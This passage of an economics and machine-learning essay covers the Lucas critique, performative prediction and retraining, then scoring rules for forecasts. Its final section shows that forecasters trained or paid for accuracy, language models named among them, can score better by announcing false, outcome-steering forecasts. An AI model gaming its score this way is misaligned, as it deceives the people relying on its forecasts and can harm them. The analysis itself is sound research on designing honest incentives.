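Many relationships pass tests for whether they shift when policy changes. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) reviewed the published tests statistically and found that support for the critique disappeared once it discounted models with questionable specifications. But the tests cannot reliably detect a shift, so this is not strong evidence against the critique.

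### Rudebusch and Lindé

The US Federal Reserve offers a test case because its response to inflation seems to have changed. The economist John Taylor estimated that it raised interest rates by 0.81 percentage points for each extra point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Yet simple models that predict output and inflation from past data often looked stable over the whole period. In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, Rudebusch (2005) asked whether this stability contradicts the Lucas critique.

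Rudebusch simulated economies in which the Lucas critique was true by construction, because people had rational expectations and the central bank changed its rule halfway through. In the working-paper version, Rudebusch (2002) drew 5,000 samples for each combination of economy and rule change, with 30 years of quarterly data before the change and 30 years after. Rudebusch then fitted a simple model to each sample and tested it for a break. The test was set to report a break 5 percent of the time when there was none. In the forward-looking economies, where there was a break, the test detected it in about 6 percent of samples in the median case and 16 percent in the most favorable case.

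A test this weak provides very little evidence. Even in the most favorable case, an economist who started with a 50 percent belief that the coefficients had shifted should still put the chance at 47 percent after the test detected no shift.

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, had reached a similar result with a different simulated economy. The critique mattered a good deal in that economy, but the super exogeneity test could not detect this in small samples. Rudebusch objected that Lindé's type of model doesn't capture the movements of real economies well, and that it described monetary policy in terms of the money supply, which is hard to interpret for much of the period.

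Both economists therefore found that the test usually misses a real change. They disagree about whether the change is large enough to matter. Rudebusch argues that it is modest, because the fitted models responded to shocks in similar ways whichever rule had produced the data. But some differences could matter when advising a central bank on how far to raise rates. In one economy that Rudebusch considers consistent with US data, the estimated effect of interest rates on output averaged 0.03 under Taylor's earlier rule and 0.10 under the later one, though these estimates are imprecise.

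Rudebusch also doubts that weak tests explain the apparent stability, because similar tests have found breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several other models, including some designed to survive policy changes. But a test's power depends on the size of the break and the noise in the data, so finding breaks elsewhere doesn't show that the tests would detect one here.

Two of Rudebusch's choices also made a large shift less likely. Taylor's estimate of 0.81 makes the simulated economy unstable, because a central bank can't control inflation if it raises rates by less than inflation has risen, so Rudebusch increased the figure to 1.1. *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models* (2009) used a model that allows such a weak response, and found that the change of rule altered both the coefficients and the size of the random errors. After allowing for the change in the errors,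 it found the critique empirically relevant.

Rudebusch also left out changes in the inflation target, which he noted would have an "obvious Lucas critique effect". These include the case Lucas cared about most, the planner's permanent move to higher inflation. Such changes are also easier to detect because they shift average inflation. Hendry and Santos (2008), in *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity*, concentrate on shifts in averages because changes that leave the averages alone are relatively undetectable. The modest effects in Rudebusch's simulations are therefore good evidence about a central bank that reacts somewhat more strongly to inflation around the same target, but little evidence about one that changes the target.

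### Why successful policy flattens the Phillips curve

A relationship can also disappear from the data while the economy works as before. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* recounts a 2020 argument by the economists Michael McLeay and Silvana Tenreyro that the Phillips curve looks flatter when a central bank is better at stabilizing inflation.

To see why, take the earlier Phillips curve and rearrange it so that inflation depends on unemployment. If people always expect 2 percent inflation, then

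$$\pi = 2 - 2\,(U - 6) + s,$$

where $s$ is a cost shock, such as a change in oil prices, which adds or subtracts one point with equal probability. Swings in demand, unrelated to costs, push unemployment to 5 or 7 percent unless the central bank prevents it. An analyst who draws the best line through the data will find a different slope under each of three policies.

| What the central bank does | Unemployment | Inflation | Slope in the data |
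|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 or 7 | 4 or 0 on average | $-2$ |
| Offsets demand swings and half of each cost shock | 5.75 or 6.25 | 1.5 or 2.5 | $+2$ |
| Keeps inflation at 2 percent | 5.5 or 6.5 | 2 | 0 |

The true slope is $-2$ in every row. In the second row, inflation is high when unemployment is high, because the bank lets unemployment rise only when costs have already pushed inflation up. In the third row, unemployment seems to have no effect on inflation. A government that believed this might try to lower unemployment to 4 percent. If it succeeded in a year without a cost shock, inflation would be 6 percent, even before expectations changed.

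This example differs from the mechanism Lucas described because expectations play no part in it. It is a case of confounding in which the cost shock is the common cause, and the shock affects unemployment because the central bank reacts to it. But the example supports the broader claim that a relationship estimated under one policy rule changes under another. It also shows that a stable economy can be hard to learn from, because the bank has removed the variation an analyst needs.

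A central bank sets one interest rate for the whole country, so it can't offset a boom in a single region. Economists can therefore compare regions to estimate how unemployment affects inflation locally, but they generally need a full model of the economy to turn a regional estimate into a national one.

### When an intervention is small enough

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that people's responses to past policy remain a good guide to the effects of what they called modest interventions. People are used to some unexplained variation in policy. If a central bank's move falls within that variation, they have little reason to think the rule has changed, so they keep behaving as before.

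Leeper and Zha proposed to measure this by comparing the intervention's effect on a variable with the effects that ordinary policy surprises have over the same period. If the effect is more than about two standard deviations, the intervention is no longer modest. As a simple illustration, suppose surprises in the interest rate are independent from quarter to quarter and have a standard deviation of 0.25 points. Over $n$ quarters, their sum has a standard deviation of $0.25\sqrt{n}$. If the bank surprises people by 0.25 points in the same direction every quarter, the ratio is

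$$\frac{0.25\,n}{0.25\sqrt{n}} = \sqrt{n}.$$

After one quarter, the ratio is 1 and nobody has reason to notice. After four quarters, it is 2, which is about the limit. After eight, it is 2.8, and surprises with a total that large in either direction would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. People who kept track would conclude that the rule had changed, even though each move was ordinary.

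A calculation like this covers only what people can infer from the bank's moves themselves. If the bank announces that a quarter-point rise is the first step of a new strategy, people can change their expectations immediately, even though the rise is small.

The condition can fail in realistic cases. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* examines what path of interest rates the Federal Reserve should have chosen for the eight quarters from the start of 2006, using data available at the time. One version of the method assumes that each move surprises people. It produced a path with much higher rates than the Federal Reserve set. Reaching those rates would have required large surprises for several quarters in a row, which the paper acknowledges makes the assumption less credible.

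### Combining several kinds of policy news

For larger changes, the advisor has to account for people's expectations of the new rule. The usual way is to build a structural model, but *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us About Policy Counterfactuals?* (McKay and Wolf, 2023) shows that past data is sometimes enough. The method needs data on several kinds of policy news, such as surprise changes that take effect immediately and announcements of future changes.

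The engineering example shows how it works. Suppose a government that had always followed rule A had occasionally announced next year's cost in advance. Its data would then show two effects on this year's enrollment:

- A surprise cut of $1,000 for this year only adds 2,000 students.
- News that next year's cost will be $1,000 lower removes 1,500 students, because some of them wait.

Under rule B, people expect 80 percent of a cut to carry over into the next year. The government can reproduce this by combining a full surprise cut with 80 percent of the announced one, which gives

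$$2{,}000 - 0.8 \times 1{,}500 = 800.$$

This is correct for rule B, and the government found it without knowing any structural parameters. For a permanent $5,000 cut, the same method gives $5 \times (2{,}000 - 1{,}500) = 2{,}500$ extra students, which is also correct.

Christopher Sims and Tao Zha proposed an older method in 1995 that uses only the first kind of news. It imposes the new rule through a fresh surprise each year, so students never expect the low cost to last. As a result, it predicts 2,000 extra students instead of 800. McKay and Wolf's method gives people all the news at the start, so they anticipate the new rule as well as live under it.

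This method requires two main assumptions. First, the economy must respond in proportion, so that a cut twice as large has twice the effect and a rise of the same size has the opposite effect. Second, people must care about policy only through its current and expected future path. For example, students who expect a cost of $9,000 next year must behave the same way whether it comes from a rule or a single announcement. Many standard models of the economy satisfy the second assumption, including some with very different kinds of households. It fails when people try to infer something else from policy. In Lucas's Phillips curve model, producers try to judge whether a price rise reflects demand or general inflation, so the method doesn't cover that model, although it is otherwise robust to the Lucas critique.

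McKay and Wolf also caution that their method is better suited to changes in how policy reacts to events than to changes in the economy's long-run position, such as a new inflation target. So neither their method nor Rudebusch's simulations cover a higher target.

The method in principle needs evidence on news about policy at every future date, but economists have only a few kinds of such evidence. McKay and Wolf used two well-known sets of US interest-rate surprises, one mostly short-lived and the other more gradual. They asked how the economy would have responded to a shock to investment technology if the Federal Reserve had followed other rules. For each rule, they chose the combination of the two surprises that came closest to matching it and measured how far off that combination was.

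The approximation was good for several rules, including one that targeted total spending in the economy. It was poor for a rule that held interest rates constant, because rates still fell too much in the closest combination. Users can therefore tell from a poor fit when the evidence doesn't reach far enough. The method worked as well as it did partly because the investment shock faded quickly. A longer-lasting shock would require evidence on announcements about policy much further ahead, and such evidence is scarcer.

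### Choosing a policy when the estimates are uncertain

McKay and Wolf show how to find the best policy if the responses are known. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* adds a way to choose a policy when those responses are uncertain. The usual practice is to treat the best estimates as exact.

This tends to produce overconfident advice. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and its best estimate is that each point on the interest rate lowers inflation by 1 point, with a standard error of 0.5. Treating the estimate as exact, it raises rates by 2 points. The average squared miss is then $2^2 \times 0.25 = 1$. If it raises rates by only 1.6 points, it expects to fall 0.4 points short, but an error in the estimate does less damage:

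$$0.4^2 + 1.6^2 \times 0.25 = 0.8.$$

The paper compared the two approaches in simulations based on US monetary data. Averaging over the plausible responses gave a lower expected loss than using the best estimates in at least 95 percent of cases. The paper also measured regret, the extra loss compared with a policymaker who knew the true responses. The median regret from using the best estimates was almost 8 times the median regret from averaging when policy worked through surprises, and 3 times when the bank announced its path in advance.

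These figures reflect uncertainty about a model's parameters, assuming its general form is right. If people react to a new rule in a way the model leaves out, averaging over parameter values won't correct the mistake. Even announced policies avoid the Lucas critique only if McKay and Wolf's assumptions hold and people believe the announcement.

### Which policy questions can past data answer?

Past data are usually a good basis for a single decision of a familiar kind and size, such as whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a point this month, as long as people don't take it as a sign of a new rule. They can also help with a moderate change in how a central bank reacts to inflation, if there is evidence on the effects of both surprise and announced policy changes. In either case, the advisor needs estimates of policy's causal effects. A line fitted to past inflation and unemployment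 isn't enough, as the flat Phillips curve shows.

Forecasting the effects of a higher inflation target or a permanent guaranteed income is likely to require a structural model, because either policy would change expectations in ways that past data don't cover. But a structural model isn't necessarily more stable than a simple one. *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* cites work by Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer, who found that some forward-looking models may be less stable across changes in US monetary policy than backward-looking models that fit the data better. When several models fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts for a new policy, an advisor should report the range of forecasts. The forecasts may still match on the direction of an effect, or on which of two policies would do better.

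Some questions remain open even with good data and a good model. McKay and Wolf's method finds one outcome consistent with a new rule but can't rule out others, and economic theory may allow several. A central bank's promise to raise rates sharply if inflation rises out of control is also hard to evaluate. If people believe the promise, inflation stays low and the bank never has to act, so we can't tell from the data whether it would have. The same is true of a government's promise never to build a dam on the flood plain, if families believe it and stay away.

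## How does machine learning model predictions that change their own data?

Lucas and his critics argued about models of whole economies, but a prediction about one person can also change what happens to that person. If a bank's credit model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on outcomes that the old model influenced.

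Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models regularly, whatever caused the change. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied the changes that a model itself causes and what happens when the model is repeatedly retrained in response. The paper started the field of the same name.

### From models to data

A model's parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts. In ordinary machine learning, training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss, a measure of error, on data from a fixed distribution. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a map $D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of data that results from using the model with parameters $\theta$. A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it produces:

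$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

Here $Z$ is one person's data and $\ell$ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because a new model changes both the predictions and the data.

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance $d$ apart, the data distributions they produce are at most $\varepsilon d$ apart. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance you would have to move the data points to turn one into the other.

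The simplest possible model predicts a single number $q$, the chance that a borrower in some group will default. Suppose the share who do default is

$$R(q) = 0.2 + 0.5q,$$

the same response function as in the earlier example of a bank that might fail. If the bank expects no defaults and charges its lowest rate, 20 percent of borrowers default. Each extra 10 points of predicted risk adds 5 points of actual risk, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

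### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if it best fits the data its own use produces. In the lending example, a prediction of 0.4 is stable because 40 percent of borrowers then default. If default counts as 1 and repayment as 0, the average squared error is 0.24.

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The stable prediction in this example is not optimal. The performative risk of predicting a default rate of $q$ is $0.2 + 0.1q$, so the optimal prediction is zero. If the bank predicted no defaults, 20 percent of borrowers would default, and its average squared error would be 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the stable prediction. Predicting zero is too low by 20 percentage points, but it makes borrowers easier to predict, because 80 percent of them repay instead of 60 percent.

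A bank can easily check whether its model is stable by fitting a new one to current data and seeing whether it gets the same model. Checking whether the model is optimal is much harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bank would need to know how every other model would have performed on the data that model would have produced. If the bank predicts 0.4, it can't tell from the resulting data that predicting zero would do better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers for this reason.

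### Why retraining can converge

The central theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gives conditions under which retraining leads to a stable model. It makes two assumptions about the loss:

- The loss is $\gamma$-strongly convex in the parameters. This means that its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ for each unit you move away from the best fit.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth in the data. This means that moving a data point by one unit changes the slope by at most $\beta$.

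If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{PS}$, and retraining converges to it from any starting point $\theta_0$. After $k$ rounds,

$$\|\theta_k - \theta_{PS}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^k \|\theta_0 - \theta_{PS}\|.$$

To see why, suppose a bank deploys two models a distance $d$ apart and retrains each on the data it produces. The two sets of data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of the two loss curves differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ at any point. At the best fit to the first set, the first slope is zero, so the second is at most $\beta\varepsilon d$ in size. Since the second slope changes by at least $\gamma$ per unit, the best fit to the second set is at most $\beta\varepsilon d/\gamma$ away. If $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining brings the two models closer together. Repeated retraining then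 shrinks the distance between any two starting models toward zero, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees a single model that retraining leaves unchanged.

In the lending example, the slope of the squared error $(q - y)^2$ is $2(q - y)$, so $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2 and the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. Retraining from a prediction of 0 gives 0.20, 0.30, 0.35 and so on, halving the distance to 0.40 each time. The 1954 theorem requires only a continuous response, but it does not provide a way to find the self-consistent forecast or rule out there being more than one.

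Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are close together when sensitivity is low. They are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ measures how fast the loss changes as the data move. For the bank this limit is 0.5, which is large for a probability, and the actual distance is 0.4. With a sensitivity of 0.05, the limit would be 0.05, and the bank could reasonably ignore the difference.

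### When the feedback is too strong

If any of the theorem's conditions fails, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. But the theorem covers the worst case, so a model that violates a condition may still converge.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) studies what happens when a model strongly influences its own data. In one example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose people would watch a video for 2 minutes because of its quality, and each minute of predicted viewing adds 1.5 minutes of actual viewing. If the first prediction is zero, retraining raises it to 2 minutes, then 5, then 9.5, and so on without limit. The only prediction that would match the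 viewing time it produces is minus 4 minutes, which is meaningless.

Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence. Adding $\delta$ times the squared prediction to the loss divides every retrained prediction by $1 + \delta$. With $\delta = 1$, the predictions for this video settle at 4 minutes, but people then watch it for 8. The model still ranks videos correctly if every video gets the same boost from its prediction. For example, a better video, with 3 minutes' worth of quality, would settle at 6. But if each predicted minute added only 1 minute to that video's watch time, its prediction would settle at 3 and it would rank below the worse video.

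Hardt also found that when the response is a straight line, three successive predictions are enough to calculate the stable prediction without further retraining. The bank's first three predictions were 0, 0.20 and 0.30. The second change is half the first, so the strength of the feedback is 0.5 and the stable prediction is $0.2/(1 - 0.5) = 0.4$. But with real data, small sampling errors can change the result a lot. If they turned the last two figures into 0.19 and 0.32, the bank would calculate a stable prediction of 0.60.

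### Learning and steering

A model can achieve a low performative risk in two ways. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ a possible replacement, and write $\text{Risk}(\theta, D)$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on data $D$. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the new model as follows:

$$PR(\theta) = \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \big[\text{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \text{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\big].$$

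The first term is the new model's error on today's data, which learning can lower. The term in brackets is the change in error that comes from changing the data, and lowering error this way is steering. If the bank replaces its stable prediction of 0.4 with a prediction of zero, the first term is 0.40 and the second is $-0.20$. On existing data, the new model does much worse than the old one, which had an error of 0.24, so a bank that tested models only on past data would never adopt it.

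In this case, steering halves the number of defaults. A slightly riskier group of borrowers shows how it can do the opposite.

| Share who default | Stable prediction | Its error | Optimal prediction | Its error | Defaults under the optimal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.2 + 0.5q$ | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.20 | 20 percent |
| $0.3 + 0.5q$ | 0.6 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.20 | 80 percent |

For the second group, the most accurate policy is to predict that everyone will default, which causes most of them to default. A bank would lose money this way, but a company whose credit scores sold because they were accurate might not. The errors are the same in both rows, so accuracy is no guide to whether the steering is harmful or helpful.

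Fybish and Susnjak describe two responses to these performative effects, both of which the philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds unsatisfactory. One is to welcome the effects that do good, but then the forecaster's values shape the forecast and may damage its credibility. The other is to counteract the effects, which gives up any good they could do.

### Measuring performative power

How much a firm can gain from steering depends on how many people it reaches and how strongly they respond. *Performative Power* (2022) proposed to measure this as the largest average change the firm can cause in people's data:

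$$P = \sup_{f} \frac{1}{|U|} \sum_{u \in U} E\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_f(u))\big].$$

Here $U$ is the set of people, $z(u)$ is person $u$'s data now, and $z_f(u)$ is what the data would be if the firm took action $f$. The "sup" takes the largest value over all actions available to the firm, so an experiment with any single action gives a lower bound.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, ran such an experiment on search engines, whose rankings are in effect predictions of what users want. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged their search results, and they made about 57,000 searches over five months. On Google, the top result lost 42 percent of its clicks on average when the extension moved it down one place, and more than half when it moved it down two. The loss was 66 percent when the extension combined a lower position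 with advertisements or shopping boxes.

The experiment grew out of a European antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favoring its own price-comparison service in search results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate how the measurements could help in such a case. Suppose a rival service gets 80 percent of its visitors from Google, and 70 percent of those visitors click while it ranks first or second. If demotion reduces those clicks by about 53 percent, Google can influence roughly 30 percent of the service's traffic.

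The randomization makes this good evidence that position causes clicks, although 80 volunteers may not be typical users. The method is harder to apply to public forecasts because adding up effects on individuals requires that one person's response doesn't affect another's. That assumption is reasonable for web searches over a short period but false for depositors deciding whether to join a bank run.

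Competition can also reduce performative power. In a simple model that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review, two firms with interchangeable services have no performative power because users can switch. Consistent with this, IMF forecasts appear to have no influence in advanced economies, which have many other forecasters.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to predict whether the student would finish high school on time. It labeled each student low, moderate or high risk, and counselors used the labels to decide whom to help first. A high-risk label was meant to help prevent the dropout it predicted.

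*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) analyzes nearly a decade of data on labels that rate students' risk of not graduating on time. The labels sorted students well. About 97 percent of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent at moderate risk and fewer than 70 percent at high risk. But as with the hospital readmission model, these figures don't show whether the labels helped anyone, because if a high-risk label leads to help and the student then graduates on time, the prediction looks wrong.

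The researchers compared students just above and below the cutoff between two labels. These students had almost the same predicted risk, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates probably came from the label. A high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from $-2.0$ to 11.6. The true effect could therefore be zero or large. The comparison also provides little evidence about students far from the cutoff.

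The labels may have had a weak effect because schools didn't know what to do with them. The state recommended attending to high-risk students first, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it didn't prescribe how to act on the scores. No one systematically recorded what help students received, so researchers can't tell whether counselors ignored the labels or offered help that didn't work.

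Perdomo, Britton and colleagues also argue that Wisconsin hardly needed individual predictions. Five schools accounted for 10 percent of the state's dropouts, and the state could have identified an equally suitable group of students using only information about schools and districts. This argument assumes that help works about equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate.

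A system with so little effect on its data easily satisfies the condition for retraining to converge. But such low sensitivity would mean that the warnings were failing. Convergence would also be slow. The state retrained its models every year, but the model for eighth graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who had been in eighth grade at least five years earlier. At that pace, the lending example would take about 15 years to get from 0 to 0.35.

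Estimating the effect was possible partly because the system assigned a few distinct labels. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that if a prediction varies continuously and depends only on a person's recorded characteristics, researchers generally can't use past data to separate the prediction's effect from the effect of those characteristics. Distinct labels or some randomness in the predictions can solve this problem. Both solutions require a record of the predictions, which organizations often have no other reason to keep.

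### Gaming the model

The applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model inflated an input to raise their scores. Researchers call this kind of gaming strategic classification, and it is a special case of performative prediction. In general, an applicant with characteristics $x$ presents the bank with whatever $x'$ gives the greatest benefit after subtracting the cost of the change:

$$x' = \arg\max_{x'}\,\big[f_\theta(x') - c(x, x')\big].$$

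Here $f_\theta$ is the applicant's score and $c$ is the cost of changing the facts behind it. In a simulation by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, applicants could alter some facts, such as their number of credit lines, but not others, such as their age. They shifted each alterable fact in proportion to the weight the model gave it, and shifted it more when $c$ was low. A low $c$ therefore makes the data more sensitive to the model, and retraining can keep up with the applicants only if $c$ is high enough.

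The optimal model is the bank's best move in a game where it goes first and applicants respond. Finding it requires assumptions about what applicants know and want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that the usual assumption, that applicants are perfectly rational, gives fragile results. Under that assumption, applicants just below a cutoff all move up to it while those further away do nothing, and if some applicants don't game the system, there may be no stable model. Adding noise to the modeled responses makes the conclusions more robust.

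### What the map leaves out

Outside strategic classification, performative prediction usually assumes that data respond smoothly to predictions and leaves out the goals behind people's responses. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) identifies this as the main difference between performative prediction and models of gaming.

Performative prediction differs from the Lucas critique in how it works out people's responses. Lucas wrote people's behavior as a function $\theta(\lambda)$ of the policy rule, much as $D(\theta)$ makes data a function of the model in use. In both cases, data from the old regime can mislead anyone planning a new one. But Lucas wanted to derive the function from what people want and expect. Moll quotes the economist Thomas Sargent praising rational expectations for eliminating expectations as free variables "while adding no free parameters". In performative prediction,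 the whole function is unknown, and the forecaster learns about it mainly by deploying models and watching what happens. This avoids doubtful assumptions about what people know, but it gives much less guidance about untried policies.

Knowing the sensitivity helps the bank estimate the risk of predictions it hasn't made. Suppose the bank has only predicted 0.4 and knows that $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. From its existing data, it can work out that a prediction of 0.3 would have a performative risk between 0.20 and 0.30. For a prediction of zero, the range is 0.20 to 0.60. Like Leeper and Zha's test for modest interventions, the calculation is most useful for small changes in the prediction.

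Kehrenberg and colleagues also point out that the basic map has no memory, so it assumes people react to each model as if it were the first. It therefore can't describe the engineering students from the earlier example, whose response to a cut in cost depended on the policy rule they were used to. A map could describe them if its input were the whole rule instead of this year's cost, but only after they had learned the rule.

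Later work lets people's responses depend on their current situation as well as on the model. Retraining can still converge, but it takes longer. Suppose defaults move only halfway toward their new level before the bank retrains. Starting from a long-standing prediction of 0, the bank's next predictions are 0.20, 0.25 and 0.29 instead of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.35. Hardt's shortcut, applied to the first three predictions (0, 0.20 and 0.25), would wrongly give a stable value of 0.27, when the true one is still 0.40.

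Several organizations may also retrain on data that they jointly influence. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (2022) found that such systems can converge or become chaotic, even when each model's influence is linear. The theory also has to cover neural networks, whose loss is generally not convex in their parameters. One extension defines sensitivity by how strongly the data respond to changes in a model's predictions instead of its parameters, and shows that retraining can converge without this convexity.

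For governments, a more immediate problem is that they can deploy only a few policies and have limited data on each. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, show how to calculate confidence regions from such data. An error in one round's estimate changes the next round's data, so the final estimate contains errors from every round. In the lending example, with a feedback of 0.5, the standard error after many rounds is about 1.15 times the one calculated from the last round's data alone. With a feedback of 0.9, it is 2.3 times as large. Gao and colleagues found that conventional confidence regions, which ignore the earlier errors, can miss the stable model far more often than they should.

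## Does rewarding accuracy make a forecaster honest?

A lender can lower its prediction error by making its borrowers easier to predict, even if its predictions become less truthful. Paying or training any forecaster for accuracy can create an incentive to do the same. A forecast is honest, as the term is used here, if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have heard it. If the forecaster knows how the outcome depends on the forecast, only a self-consistent forecast is honest.

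### The Brier score

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed grading probability forecasts by their squared error, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0 as in the lending example. A lower score is better. If the forecaster announces $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The term $(p-q)^2$ measures how far the forecast is from the true chance. The term $q(1-q)$ measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest when the chances are even. A forecaster who can't affect $q$ can reduce only the first term, so it does best by announcing $q$. If the true chance is 0.4, announcing 0.4 gives an expected score of 0.24, and announcing 0.3 gives 0.25.

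Any score under which honesty does best in this way is called a proper scoring rule. Another example is the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. AI developers now train forecasters with these scores. For example, *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to train a language model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

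The guarantee of honesty holds only if neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) points out that McCarthy stated this condition in 1956.

### Why a false forecast can score better

The bank-failure example uses the same response function as the lending example, $R(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p$, so a forecast of 0 again gets a better Brier score than the honest forecast of 0.4.

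| Announced chance | True chance | Squared distance from the truth | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The gain of 0.08 in predictability is twice the cost of the false forecast.

Even a tiny lie can raise the forecaster's score. Announcing 0.39 instead of the honest 0.40 loses 0.000025 in accuracy and gains about 0.001 in predictability. The loss grows with the square of the lie, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the lie is small. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved that for any strictly proper scoring rule, not just the Brier score, there are response functions with a single self-consistent forecast that is not the best-scoring one. Under fairly mild assumptions about which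 response functions are likely, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

How far the best-scoring forecast is from the truth depends on the scoring rule. Under the logarithmic score, calling the bank perfectly safe risks an infinite penalty, so the best-scoring forecast is about 0.18, when the true chance is 0.29.

In this example the false forecast helps depositors, but it can also hurt them. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank that has three self-consistent forecasts of a run, 10, 60 and 90 percent, with the response function

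$$R(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

The honest forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both have an expected Brier score of 0.09. But a forecaster who announces that a bank run is certain raises the true chance to about 95 percent and gets the best available score, 0.054, so rewarding accuracy here rewards the forecaster for making a bank run more likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues also showed how large the lie can be. If the slope of the response function is never steeper than $L$, the best-scoring forecast under the Brier score satisfies

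$$|p - R(p)| \le L\,\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|.$$

If the response function has a slope of 0.5, the forecast can be off by up to 25 percentage points, and with a slope of 0.1, by up to 5. In simulations of two-outcome events, some response functions reached these limits for slopes up to 0.5.

They also simulated 948 random response functions with five possible outcomes. The best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities, which is like being 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another. The simulations show that large lies don't require a carefully chosen response function, but not how large the lies would be in practice, because nobody knows how the responses to real forecasts compare with the random ones.

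### Changing the score

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a suitable proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as desired. The designer needs to know only a limit on the slope of the response function. An exponential score of the kind they use is

$$S(p,y) = e^{Kp}\left(\tfrac{1}{K} + y - p\right),$$

where $y$ is the outcome and a higher score is better. The best-scoring forecast is then within $L/K$ of the truth. For the bank with a slope of 0.5, setting $K = 10$ leads the forecaster to announce 0.50 when the true chance is 0.45. With $K = 50$, the forecast is 0.42 and the true chance 0.41.

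The drawback is that some mistakes are penalized far more than others. A small mistake when the true chance is two thirds lowers the expected score $e^{K/6}$ times as much as the same mistake at one half. That is about 5 times as much with $K = 10$, but more than 4,000 times as much with $K = 50$. An AI trained this way might learn little about events with even chances, and a human expert paid this way could earn millions of dollars on some questions and a few cents on others. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every score with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance.

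The exponential score also favors the highest of several self-consistent forecasts, which for a bank would be the one giving the highest probability of failure. A designer can reverse the score to favor the lowest, but must then decide in advance which outcome to encourage. If there are three or more possible outcomes and the designer knows only a limit on the forecaster's influence, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

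### Lying about an option nobody chooses

An advisor who forecasts each policy option separately can avoid some of these problems, because the chance of success under a given option may not depend on what the advisor says. But the advisor can still influence which option the government picks.

Suppose option A has a 50 percent chance of success and option B has a 10 percent chance, and a minister picks whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the minister picks A and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster is honest about B but calls A hopeless, the minister picks B, and the expected score improves to 0.09 because B's failure is easy to predict. The chance of success has fallen from 50 percent to 10 percent, but the forecaster's record looks excellent because the forecast for B was correct and nobody tests the false forecast for A.

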